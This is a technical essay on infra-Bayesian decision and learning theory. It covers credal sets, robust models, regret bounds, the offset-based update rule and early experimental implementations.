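Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) motivates the theory partly by *irreflexivity*, the principle that an agent cannot contain a full model of something more complex than itself. The principle applies to the physical world, which contains the agent, and to agents that predict one another. Suppose Omega has a perfect model of Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, that model would contain a perfect model of Bob. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all easy to compute therefore starts out certain that the world is easy to compute, which is probably false.

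Irreflexivity is a claim about agents with limited computation, so it does not apply to players who share a reflective oracle.

A reader of Gelb's account objected that an agent can sometimes learn which process it faces without being able to simulate it. Consider a class of just two functions that label graphs with whole numbers. The first gives the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no two connected points match. The second gives that number plus one. A triangle needs three colours, so seeing whether its label is 3 or 4 is enough to identify the true function. Yet for large graphs, both functions are extremely slow to compute by any known method. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole class and is not determined by the complexity of single hypotheses.

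The reply in that discussion accepted the principle but called it mostly immaterial. A designer would need a hypothesis class that they can write down without already knowing almost everything, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Such a class is extremely implausible.

The argument from irreflexivity sounded like a proof, but this reply depends on a judgement of plausibility. That judgement is reasonable for an agent that has to act. After seeing the triangle's label, the agent knows the right function but still can't work out how many colours a large graph needs. To update, a Bayesian agent also has to compute the probability that each model assigned to its observations.

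### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains every distribution its members approach. For a coin, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent assigns no probabilities to which member is correct. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight.

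The *lower expectation* of a quantity f under a credal set Ψ is its expectation under the worst member:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Subjects price bets that pay $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour. For each urn, they usually value red and black equally, but they value bets on the second urn less than bets on the first.

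No prior explains these prices. If an agent gives red a probability of q, the bet on red is worth $100q and the bet on black is worth $100(1 − q), so the two add up to $100 for either urn. An agent that uses the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of red in the second urn values each bet at $40, because the worst case is 0.4 for the bet on red and 0.6 for the bet on black. For the first urn, the interval is the single point 0.5, so each bet is worth $50.

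Restricting the theory to closed convex sets loses no generality. The expectation under a mixture is an average of the expectations under its parts, so it cannot be below the smallest of them. A set that contains only 0.4 and 0.6 therefore leads to the same decisions as the whole interval between them.

Choosing the action with the highest lower expectation is mathematically the same as playing a game against an opponent who picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. Kosoy stresses that this opponent is only a way of representing caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify.

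### A bet with an adversarial questioner

Gelb presents a thought experiment with a real adversary, Omega. There are two yes–no questions, A and B, and the answer to each is independently yes with probability 1/2. Omega, who is good at predicting both the true answers and its opponent's replies, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can answer yes, answer no, or decline to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

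Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his reply has no influence on the true answer. He expects to be right half the time, so he values a bet at

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05

and accepts. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions. In all other cases, Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His actual expected result is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Over 100 bets, Bob expects to win $5 but loses $47.50 on average. In decision theory, a *Dutch book* is a series of bets that looks acceptable but leads to a sure loss.

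Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. She accepts the same probabilities for the true answers but has no probabilities for how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains every joint distribution consistent with this. Suppose she plans to answer yes to both questions. In one member of the set, Omega asks B if A's answer is yes and B's is no, and asks A otherwise. She is then right only when both answers are yes, and her expected result is −0.475. For every other fixed plan for answering, some member gives an equally bad expected result. Declining is worth 0 under every member of the set, so Ingrid declines.

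Ingrid's refusal depends on Omega's ability to predict her. If she could choose her answer by tossing a fair coin that Omega could not predict, she would be right with probability 1/2 whichever question Omega asked, and the bet would be worth 0.05. As Kosoy notes, randomizing can strictly improve the guaranteed value under a credal set, although it never helps a Bayesian. Infra-Bayesian theory often assumes deterministic policies and treats any coin or random number generator as part of the environment. Ingrid can then allow for the possibility that her coin is biased or that Omega can read it.

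Bob can also avoid the bet if he believes that the question depends on his answers. The question comes before the answer, and in an ordinary environment a percept cannot depend on a later action. Bob therefore has to represent the dependence as if his answer changed the truth, making any answer wrong with probability 3/4. This is an odd model of cause and effect, but it gives the bet the correct value, so Bob declines.

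Bob has to get the direction of the dependence right as well as believe that it exists. Suppose he gives equal weight to a hostile Omega, who makes him wrong 3/4 of the time, and a helpful one, who makes him right 3/4 of the time. His chance of being right is again 1/2, so he bets. After one loss, the hostile model has a weight of 3/4 and his chance of being right falls to 0.375. Another bet would then be worth about −0.21, so he stops.

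Bayesian learning thus protects Bob from the questioners that his models describe. A cleverer Omega could let him win for a while before turning on him, and Bob would need another model to describe that strategy. Ingrid's single credal set covers all of these strategies, and she does not have to simulate any of them.

### Robust models

To apply credal sets to repeated decisions, Appel and Kosoy define a *robust model* M as a rule that assigns each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. The agent calculates its reward from its action and the observation. The value of an action under M is its lower expected reward, and the *maximin value* of M is the highest value of any action.

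An environment is *consistent* with M if, after every history and for every action, the distribution of the next observation belongs to M(a). The distribution may change from round to round, and an adversary who has watched everything the agent did may choose it. A model is *true* if the actual environment is consistent with it, so several models in a class can be true at once.

Suppose an agent can pull an arm that gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and considers three claims about the probability that the reward is 1. The table shows which claims are true of three arms that each give an average reward of 0.6.

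| Claim about the probability | Guaranteed value | Arm that always has 0.6 | Arm that alternates 0.5 and 0.7 | Arm that alternates 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.6 | true | false | false |
| Between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 | true | true | false |
| Anything | 0 | true | true | true |

A claim that specifies less fits more environments but guarantees less reward. If the agent could instead take a sure reward of 0.5, it would pull the arm under the exact claim and take the 0.5 under the other two.

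The table also shows that robust models weaken the grain-of-truth condition but do not remove it. The third arm violates the interval claim, because consistency applies to every round and an average of 0.6 is not enough. If the agent's class contained only the first two claims, neither would be true of this arm, and the theory would guarantee nothing. A designer can always add the claim "anything" to ensure that the class contains a true model, but a guarantee of 0 is worthless. A useful guarantee still requires the designer to include some informative property that the environment has.

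Such a property may be much easier to find than a complete description. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities. The people in the house are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did earlier, so the robot can represent their behaviour by a set of distributions. The same definitions cover reinforcement learning in episodes if we count a policy for a whole episode as one action and everything that happens in the episode as one observation.

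Kosoy gives a more detailed example about traffic lights. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a cross street intersects both. The expected total number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, so the agent can learn it. How these trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights themselves, and the model does not specify that division.

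Suppose there are 1,000 leisure trips and 500 trips along the cross street, and each light has a 60-second cycle. If a light is red for r seconds of each cycle, a driver arrives during the red with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait is r²/120 seconds. The setting with the best worst case makes every light red for 30 seconds. Total waiting time is then 15,000 seconds, however the leisure trips divide.

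A planner who was sure that everyone would go to the beach could shorten the red light on the beach road to 20 seconds and lengthen the one on the cinema road to 50. This would reduce the total to about 10,400 seconds if everyone did go to the beach, but raise it to about 27,900 if they all went to the cinema.

### Regret against the maximin value

The regret of a policy against a robust model M over T rounds is

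max over environments consistent with M of (T × maximin value of M − expected total reward).

Regret therefore compares the learner with an agent that knows M from the start but does not know how the environment will behave within the limits M sets. The learner should have low regret whichever model in its class is true.

This standard is weaker than regret against the best action in hindsight. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or pull an arm whose probability of giving a reward of 1 is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The maximin value is 0.5. If the arm's probability is 0.8 in every round, an agent that takes the guaranteed 0.5 for 1,000 rounds has no regret against this model, but its total reward is 300 less than it would expect from always pulling the arm.

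The learner has to do better if its class contains a more informative true model. If one of its models gave the arm a probability of exactly 0.8, that model would also be true, and its maximin value would be 0.8. A learner with low regret against both models would have to earn nearly 0.8 per round. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner always earns at least about as much as the highest maximin value of any true model. It can therefore take advantage of an environment that is not hostile, but only as far as its models describe that environment's regularities.

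In return, the weaker standard requires fewer assumptions. With many actions, a guarantee in hindsight usually requires the reward to vary regularly with the action, for example linearly. The traffic example violates this because drivers might abruptly change their habits when a light's duration passes some threshold. Kosoy requires only that the *set* of possible outcome distributions vary regularly with the action.

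*Robust Markov decision processes*, an older and better-known approach, also use sets of distributions. They usually start from a known simulation and allow the real transition probabilities to differ from the simulated ones by a limited amount. If the simulation gives a transition a probability of 0.7 and the limit is 0.1, the agent trains in the simulation and plans for the worst probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The simulation must be accurate enough, and the agent must be able to learn it exactly. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent does not know the sets in advance. It may have to learn whether the right interval is 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.1 to 0.3, and its only data come from an environment that can behave differently in each round.

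An infra-Bayesian agent can also have ordinary probabilities for its robust models. Aryal and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by how the agent combines them. It averages over models using their prior weights, and takes the minimum within each model. The value of an action is therefore

Σ w(M) · (lower expected reward of the action under M).

This limits the agent's pessimism. Suppose a model with weight 0.8 gives the arm an exact probability of 0.6, and a model with weight 0.2 allows anything to happen, including a failure of the otherwise certain payment. The arm is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the payment is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The second model adds 0 to both, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the second model instead allows anything from the arm but guarantees the payment, the payment is worth 0.50 and the agent takes it. The agent therefore guards against an unknown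 danger only if some action would help.

### Updating a set of distributions

A Bayesian agent conditions its distribution on what it observes. If an infra-Bayesian agent conditioned each member of its credal set separately, it could abandon a good plan halfway through.

In the following example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent, which then calls heads or tails. The agent cannot randomize, and it has Knightian uncertainty about which of two worlds it is in. The rewards are:

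| | Coin heads, call heads | Coin heads, call tails | Coin tails, call heads | Coin tails, call tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to call tails whatever happens. Its expected reward is 0.5 in world 1 and 0.75 in world 2, so it guarantees at least 0.5. Calling the side the agent sees has an expected reward of 1 in world 1 but only 0.3 in world 2.

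Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions each world separately, calling heads gives at least 0.1, while calling tails might give 0. So the agent calls heads, which follows a plan that guaranteed only 0.3 when another plan guaranteed 0.5. An agent that changes its ranking of plans in this way is *dynamically inconsistent*.

The mistake comes from forgetting how well each world would have treated the agent if the coin had landed tails. To keep track of this, infra-Bayesianism replaces each distribution with a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a total reward g the value

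λ · E_μ[g] + b,

and the agent takes the minimum over all pairs. At the beginning, λ is 1 and b is 0. Let L equal 1 for histories that fit the new observation and 0 for all others. Aryal and colleagues write the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g]).

The first part removes the excluded histories without scaling the rest back up to a total of 1, so it retains the probability of the observation. The second part adds the reward the agent would have expected from the excluded histories.

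In the example, each world gave heads a probability of 0.5, so both scales become 0.5. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have called tails. This adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the offset of world 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the offset of world 2. The agent now compares its calls:

| | World 1 | World 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
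| Call tails | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values the two plans had before the toss, so the agent calls tails, as it intended. In general, the updated value of a way of continuing equals the original value of the whole plan that contains it, so updating cannot change the ranking. A final step shifts and rescales all the pairs together so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Here it turns 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.1 and 0.5, which preserves the order.

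The pairs also let evidence count for or against individual members of a set. Suppose the observation had a probability of 0.5 in world A and 0.01 in world B, and the agent would have received a reward of 0.5 in either world if it had observed anything else. The offsets are then 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. An action that gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B has a value of 0.75 in A and 0.495 in B. An action that gives 0 in A and 1 in B has a value of 0.25 in A and 0.505 in B. The agent prefers the first action because its minimum value is higher, so it acts mainly on the world in which the observation was more likely. With the scales alone, both actions would have had a minimum of 0.

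If there is only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every action's value and the scale multiplies every value by the same factor, so neither affects the choice. The rule then reduces to Bayes' rule, as Aryal and colleagues confirm.

With more than one pair, the updated beliefs depend on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in the excluded histories. Two agents with the same initial credal set and the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if their rewards differ. In Bayesian updating, the new beliefs depend only on the prior and the evidence.

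The guarantee of 0.5 applies to a complete plan judged before the toss, and an agent that reconsiders after heads loses it. One can still object that after heads the agent has no reason to care about rewards it would have received after tails. But regret, like the guarantee, is a property of a whole policy from the first round, so an agent that wants low regret has a reason to keep to its original plan, even if a person in its place might not.

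### How the theory developed

Kosoy began with the grain of truth problem. Even an agent that cannot simulate its opponent might notice regularities in the opponent's behaviour. She proposed representing these regularities with *incomplete models*, which are convex sets of environments. For example, an incomplete model of two bits might require only that they differ, without assigning probabilities to 01 and 10.

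Her *Bayes-Savage agents* replaced the maximin rule with one named after the statistician Leonard Savage, choosing the policy whose largest possible regret was smallest. The two rules can lead to different choices, for example between a certain reward of 0.5 and an arm whose average reward is between 0.4 and 0.8. A maximin agent takes the certain 0.5. That choice can fall short of the best one by 0.3, while pulling the arm can fall short by at most 0.1, so a Bayes-Savage agent that had to settle on one of them would pull the arm.

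Kosoy had rejected maximin because it can give an agent in an ordinary bandit problem no reason to prefer an arm that has yielded high payoffs. If one incomplete model allows every possible set of fixed payoffs, no policy can guarantee more than the lowest possible payoff. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by dividing the possibilities among many narrower hypotheses and requiring low regret against each. Bayes-Savage agents also lacked a consistent way to update and had to fix their entire policy in advance.

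Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* applied the idea to prediction, with a method related to logical induction. Its forecaster has a countable list of properties that a sequence might have, each represented by a closed convex set of distributions. If the sequence has one of these properties, the forecasts converge to the corresponding set. When every second bit is 0, for instance, the forecaster learns to predict those bits, even if an incomputable process produces the others. But it only predicts, and its forecasts don't affect what happens next.

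In August 2020, Kosoy and Appel began publishing a sequence of posts extending incomplete models to agents that act. They first tried plain sets of environments but found no satisfactory way to update them, so they introduced the pairs with offsets. In an Alignment Forum overview, adamShimi describes the result as a basis for learning theory that works without a true complete hypothesis and updates without discarding useful information, but warns that the posts are dense and hard to follow. Gelb's later introduction mostly uses credal sets and brings in more general objects only in its fifth part, for problems like Newcomb's.

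The 2020 sequence handles Newcomb's problem with the *Nirvana trick*. The agent's hypothesis contains one environment in which the predictor has predicted one-boxing and another in which it has predicted two-boxing. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it receives an enormous reward, called Nirvana. The worst case is therefore always an environment where the prediction is correct. With the payoffs used earlier, taking one box then guarantees 10 and taking both guarantees 5, so the agent takes one box. It chooses as though the prediction depended on its policy, although no environment in the set does. If the Nirvana reward is infinite, the trick requires deterministic policies, because an agent that randomized could have some chance of contradicting either prediction, and even a small chance of an infinite reward would outweigh everything else.

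## What infra-Bayesian learners can be proved and shown to achieve

An infra-Bayesian learner should earn nearly the maximin value of whichever robust model is true. Whether any learner can do this, and how fast, depends on how many actions it has and how its models relate those actions to one another.

When there are only a few actions, the existing bandit algorithm EXP3 has regret of order √T against a true model, as Kosoy and Pathak note. EXP3 estimates every action's reward from the ones it takes, and it earns nearly as much as the best fixed action. Suppose a true model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 for one of its actions. This guarantee holds in every round, whatever the learner has done before, so the best fixed action would have earned at least 0.5 per round on average. EXP3 therefore earns nearly 0.5 per round.

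The argument applies to all true models at once, so a low-regret learner can do better in a benign environment, as Appel and Kosoy observe. If a cautious true model guarantees an average reward of 0.3 per round and a more informative one guarantees 0.7, a learner whose regret against each is at most 2,000 over a million rounds earns at least 0.698 per round on average.

But EXP3 treats every action as unrelated to the others, so it learns slowly with thousands of actions and cannot handle a continuous choice such as the duration of a red light. For these problems, the learner has to use the structure of its models.

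### Optimism about models, pessimism within them

Kosoy builds on an older algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In an ordinary bandit with N rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, UCB gives each action the score

average reward so far + 2√(ln N / number of trials)

and takes the action with the highest score. With N = 10,000, an action that has averaged 0.5 over 900 trials scores about 0.70, and one that has averaged 0.3 over 100 trials scores about 0.91. UCB tries the second. If its optimism is justified, it earns a high reward, and if not, the extra trial lowers the score.

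Kosoy's algorithm applies this optimism to robust models. Among the models that fit its observations, it picks the one with the highest maximin value, which is the most expected reward an action can guarantee in the worst environment the model allows. It then takes the action that achieves this value.

Her models use linear equations to describe which average outcomes are possible for each action. In the traffic example, one equation would fix the total number of leisure trips at an unknown constant and leave the split between beach and cinema open. For a large class of such models, her learner's regret is of order √T. No learner can improve on this rate in general, because regret of this order is unavoidable in ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

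The result needs a geometric condition, which Kosoy and Pathak call *transversality*. Let D be the set of all conceivable average outcomes, and let K be the part of D that satisfies the model's equations for a given action. The condition requires a constant S above zero such that every point p outside D that satisfies the equations also satisfies

distance from p to D ≥ S × (distance from p to K).

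For example, let D be a disc of radius 1 and let the equation describe a horizontal line. A line through the centre meets the condition with S = 1. A line 0.8 above the centre crosses the disc's edge at a slant and meets the condition with S = 0.6. A line 1 above the centre only touches the disc, so K is a single point. A point on this line 0.01 from K is only about 0.00005 from the disc. The ratio of the distance from the disc to the distance from K goes to zero as the point approaches K, so no S works and the condition rules this line out.

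Tangency is a problem because the learner has to estimate the line from noisy data. If it places the line 0.00005 too low, K grows from a single point to a segment that extends 0.01 to each side, so the estimate of the worst outcome can be wrong by 200 times the error in the line. The regret bound therefore gets worse as S gets smaller.

A regret bound that grows as √T can also have large constants. For ordinary linear bandits with d features, Kosoy cites a bound of d√(3072·T·(ln T)³) + 2 over T rounds. With ten features, this exceeds the largest possible total regret, at 2 per round, for about the first 640 million rounds. Learners may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

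### How hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy give a more general theory, which covers any class of robust models. They adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which earlier researchers used for ordinary models.

In each round, the learner has an estimate M̄ of how the environment behaves and chooses probabilities p for its actions. The dangerous models are those that agree with the estimate about the actions the learner is taking but promise much more for an action it avoids. The coefficient measures how much the learner can lose per round to such models if it chooses p as well as possible:

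dec(ε) = min over p, max over μ of E[V(M) − f(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here the action a comes from p, V(M) is the maximin value of model M, and f(a) is the reward the estimate guarantees for a. An imagined opponent assigns the models weights μ that add up to at most 1. D is the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

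In a small example, the learner can take a certain reward of 0.5 or pull a lever that gives 1 or 0. The learner's estimate is that the lever has a 0.4 chance of giving 1, while an alternative model in the class puts the chance at 0.8. Pulling the lever loses 0.1 in expected reward if the estimate is right, and not pulling it loses 0.3 if the alternative model is right. The squared distance between the two predictions is about 0.088 for the lever and 0 for the certain reward. If the learner pulls with probability q, the opponent can therefore give the alternative model a weight of at most ε²/(0.088q). Increasing q lowers this limit but loses more expected reward if the estimate is right.

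For ε = 0.1, the best compromise is to pull the lever 58% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.117. For ε = 0.01, the learner needs to pull it only 6% of the time, and the coefficient falls to 0.012.

Over T rounds, the regret is roughly T × dec(ε) plus a term for overestimated rewards, where ε² is the average squared error of the learner's estimates. If the squared errors add up to about 1 over all rounds, ε is about 1/√T. The coefficient in the example is about 1.17ε, so the first term is about 1.17√T, or 1,170 after a million rounds.

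Robust models require an asymmetric distance. D(M̄(a) → M(a)) is the distance to the model's set from the member of the estimate's set that is farthest from it. If the estimate gives the lever a probability of exactly 0.5 and the model allows anything from 0.4 to 0.8, this distance is zero because the model allows 0.5. The distance in the other direction is positive because the model also allows probabilities that the estimate does not, such as 0.8.

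The constraint is also softer than in the older theory. A model at twice the permitted squared distance can still have a weight of 1/2, whereas the constrained version that Appel and Kosoy build on excludes it. They needed this change to obtain a regret guarantee for distant models.

### An estimator that imitates a market

The learner needs an estimator whose estimates stay close to every true model and do not predict more reward than the environment delivers. The first condition implies the second for ordinary models but not for robust ones, so Appel and Kosoy have to bound the two errors separately.

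The doubling blocks of heads and tails show the difference. Suppose the learner has a single action, which pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and its only model allows any sequence of outcomes. No estimate can conflict with this model, so the first error is always zero. If the estimator predicts each reward by averaging the past ones, its prediction is about 2/3 at the start of each block of tails, where every reward is 0. By the end of a long block of tails, it has overestimated the reward by an average of about 0.15 per round over the whole sequence. The total error therefore grows in proportion to time, which would break the regret bound.

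Appel and Kosoy therefore use an estimator modelled on a prediction market, with forecasts serving as prices, as in a logical inductor. If the forecasts were predictably too high, a trader could profit by betting against them, so preventing such profits also corrects the overestimation. The estimator's error bounds depend on the size of the model class, or on the number of representative models needed to approximate the rest.

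There is also a proven lower bound on regret. It does not match the upper bound exactly, but together the two bounds determine which classes allow regret of order T^(1−α) for some α above zero.

For robust linear bandits, the new theory gives a regret bound that grows in proportion to the dimension Z of the model class, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with Z². With ten dimensions, this factor falls from 100 to 10, so the learner needs about a hundredth as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

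The second application is reinforcement learning in episodes, with a finite number of states and a credal set of next states for every state and action. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is of order

H√(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. An earlier bound for this problem was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With 100 states, ten actions and ten-step episodes, the two bounds are equal after about a billion episodes, when both allow an average regret of 1 per episode. To reduce the average to 0.01, the new bound requires about 10¹³ episodes and the old one 10¹⁵. Before the crossover, the older bound is better.

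Robustness also means that the data needed grows faster with the number of states, S. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best regret grows with √S, so doubling S doubles the data needed for a given average regret. With the new robust bound, doubling S multiplies the data needed by eight.

The algorithm behind this bound is not computationally efficient. Each robust problem is equivalent to a game between the agent and an opponent who picks the distribution of the next state. Appel and Kosoy cite a polynomial-time algorithm for such games whose regret also grows with √T, but it requires the agent to see the distribution the opponent chose, and an agent in the world sees only the next state. It remains an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate without this information.

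### Learning in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak solve the computational problem for one special case, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. The reward is a linear function of the action plus a linear function of the outcome, and each model consists of linear equations that satisfy the transversality condition. Their learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

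The learner never aims to identify the true model completely. The traffic example illustrates this, although the theorem doesn't cover it because its reward multiplies trips by waiting times. Suppose the planner keeps the lights at one setting and sees 600 trips to the beach and 400 to the cinema. It first guesses that this always happens. Then it sees 300 and 700. The straight line through these two points contains exactly the splits that add up to 1,000, so the planner now allows for all of them. If the split had stayed at 600 and 400, the planner would never have learned that others were possible, but it would have lost nothing by ignoring them.

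Real observations are noisy, so a single one cannot establish a new direction with certainty. The learner therefore represents its knowledge as an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has observed and thin in the others. In a simple version of the algorithm, the learner divides time into blocks of n rounds and repeats one action throughout each block. If the ellipsoid contains no possible average outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise, it takes the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best.

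At the end of the block, the learner checks whether the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid. If it does, the learner has earned about what it expected, which is at least close to the true maximin value because an ellipsoid that leaves out some possible outcomes makes actions look better than they are. If the average lies outside, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Each stretch multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of n.

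Averaging over n rounds leaves an error of about 1/√n per round. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, the best block length is about 10,000. The error is then about 0.01 per round, so the regret is of order 10,000, or T^(2/3).

The better algorithm recalculates the average after every observation, not just at the end of a block, and ends the block as soon as the evidence against its guess is strong enough. A block may last only a few rounds if the discrepancy is large, but much longer if it is small. This lowers the regret for a million rounds to the order of 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the slower rate mostly themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved it to √T.

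Small changes to the setting make the problem *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time solution would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the set of probability vectors over a finite list. This covers the natural case of a model that constrains the probabilities of finitely many observations.
- The actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. If they form a simplex, the learner can run EXP3 on its corners. But a 20-dimensional cube has only 40 faces and more than a million corners, so this method soon becomes impractical.
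- The equations that define the models involve products of the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

In each of these cases, even an agent that knows the true model cannot efficiently find its best action unless every NP problem has an efficient solution. Kosoy and Pathak construct another class in which learning is hard even though planning is easy.

Their definition of efficiency requires a regret of order T^(1−α) as well as polynomial running time. If it required only sublinear regret, a learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until the history was long enough for the running time to be polynomial in its length. Such a learner would meet the definition but learn nothing for a very long time.

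### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states.

The agent represents its beliefs as a set of scaled distributions with offsets, the form that infra-Bayesian updating requires. The set usually has infinitely many members, but the agent stores only its corners because only they can determine a policy's worst-case value. Updates never add corners, so the calculation stays manageable. For a bandit, the only history the agent needs to remember is how often it has pulled each arm and how often that arm has given a reward. In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, draws an action from the best one, and updates its beliefs.

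If the set has only one member, the agent should behave like a Bayesian, and in four two-armed bandits its actions and regret exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

In the next test, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. On average, it gets at most 0.3 less per round than the better arm would give, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can get 0.5 less. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one pair of probabilities, and some of these agents choose the first arm. They concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also pull the second arm, so this test shows a difference in how the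 agents represent uncertainty more than an advantage in performance.

In the *trap bandit*, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a probability of either 99% or 1% to the world being risky. A greedy Bayesian takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the others use Thompson sampling.

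| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 99% prior | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 1% prior | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |
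| 1% | Thompson sampling, 1% prior | 1.5% | 1.6 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then earns an average of 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once. An agent that kept pulling it until the first catastrophe would have a catastrophe in about 63% of runs, close to the results for the Bayesian agents that expected a safe world.

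Once the infra-Bayesian agent has learned which arm gives more reward, it avoids the trap by no longer pulling that arm, because in the worst case that arm is the trapped one. In mostly safe worlds, it therefore loses 0.4 in reward in almost every round. Its median regret is 39.6, close to the 40 it would have if it always pulled the worse arm.

With the same 1% chance per pull, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10α, where α is the probability that the world is risky. This exceeds 0.3 only when α is below 4%, so a Bayesian agent that assigns equal probability to both kinds of world would also avoid the trap. The experiment shows that infra-Bayesian caution protects an agent whose designer might badly underestimate the risk, but not that the agent does better than a Bayesian with a moderately cautious prior.

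Aryal and colleagues describe their agent's regret as linear. They measure it against the best policy for the actual world, a stricter standard than the maximin value.

Their Newcomb test involves no learning, because the agent receives the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The closed box contains 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone, and the open box always contains 1. With an accuracy of α, taking one box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. The agent correctly switches to taking one box when α exceeds 0.55. This confirms that the decision rule works, but doesn't show that the agent could learn from experience that someone was predicting it.

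### What low regret leaves open

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism's guarantees in general environments are still weak, although he thinks the theory may bring a solution closer.

His first example adapts the learner that takes a bad action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose an observation of 1 gives a loss of 1, an observation of 0 gives no loss, and the bad action adds a loss of 0.1. In a robust bandit, an environment that can alternate can also produce a 1 in every round. Even a perfect agent would then lose 1 per round, while this learner loses an average of only 0.6 per round under the alternating pattern. The worst case therefore never involves the pattern, and the learner has low regret against every robust bandit. But in an environment that does alternate,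 it loses an avoidable 0.1 in every round.

Profiting from a benign environment does not prevent this. The only robust bandits that correctly describe the alternating sequence allow any observation in any round, so the lowest loss they can guarantee is 1 per round. The learner's loss of 0.6 is already lower than that.

A richer class of partial models can correct such failures without describing the environment completely. Matolcsi considers the square-free sequence, which has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square greater than 1. No model with finitely many states describes it exactly, but a simple partial model can require a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. An environment that obeys this model can produce a 1 at two thirds of all positions, for an average loss of 0.667. If it produces the square-free sequence instead, the observations contribute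 an average loss of 0.608, and responding with the bad action raises the learner's total to 0.708. This total is higher than 0.667, so a learner with low regret against this model cannot respond that way.

But Matolcsi doubts that anyone can specify a class of partial models that covers the regularities of realistic environments and is still small enough for an agent to use.

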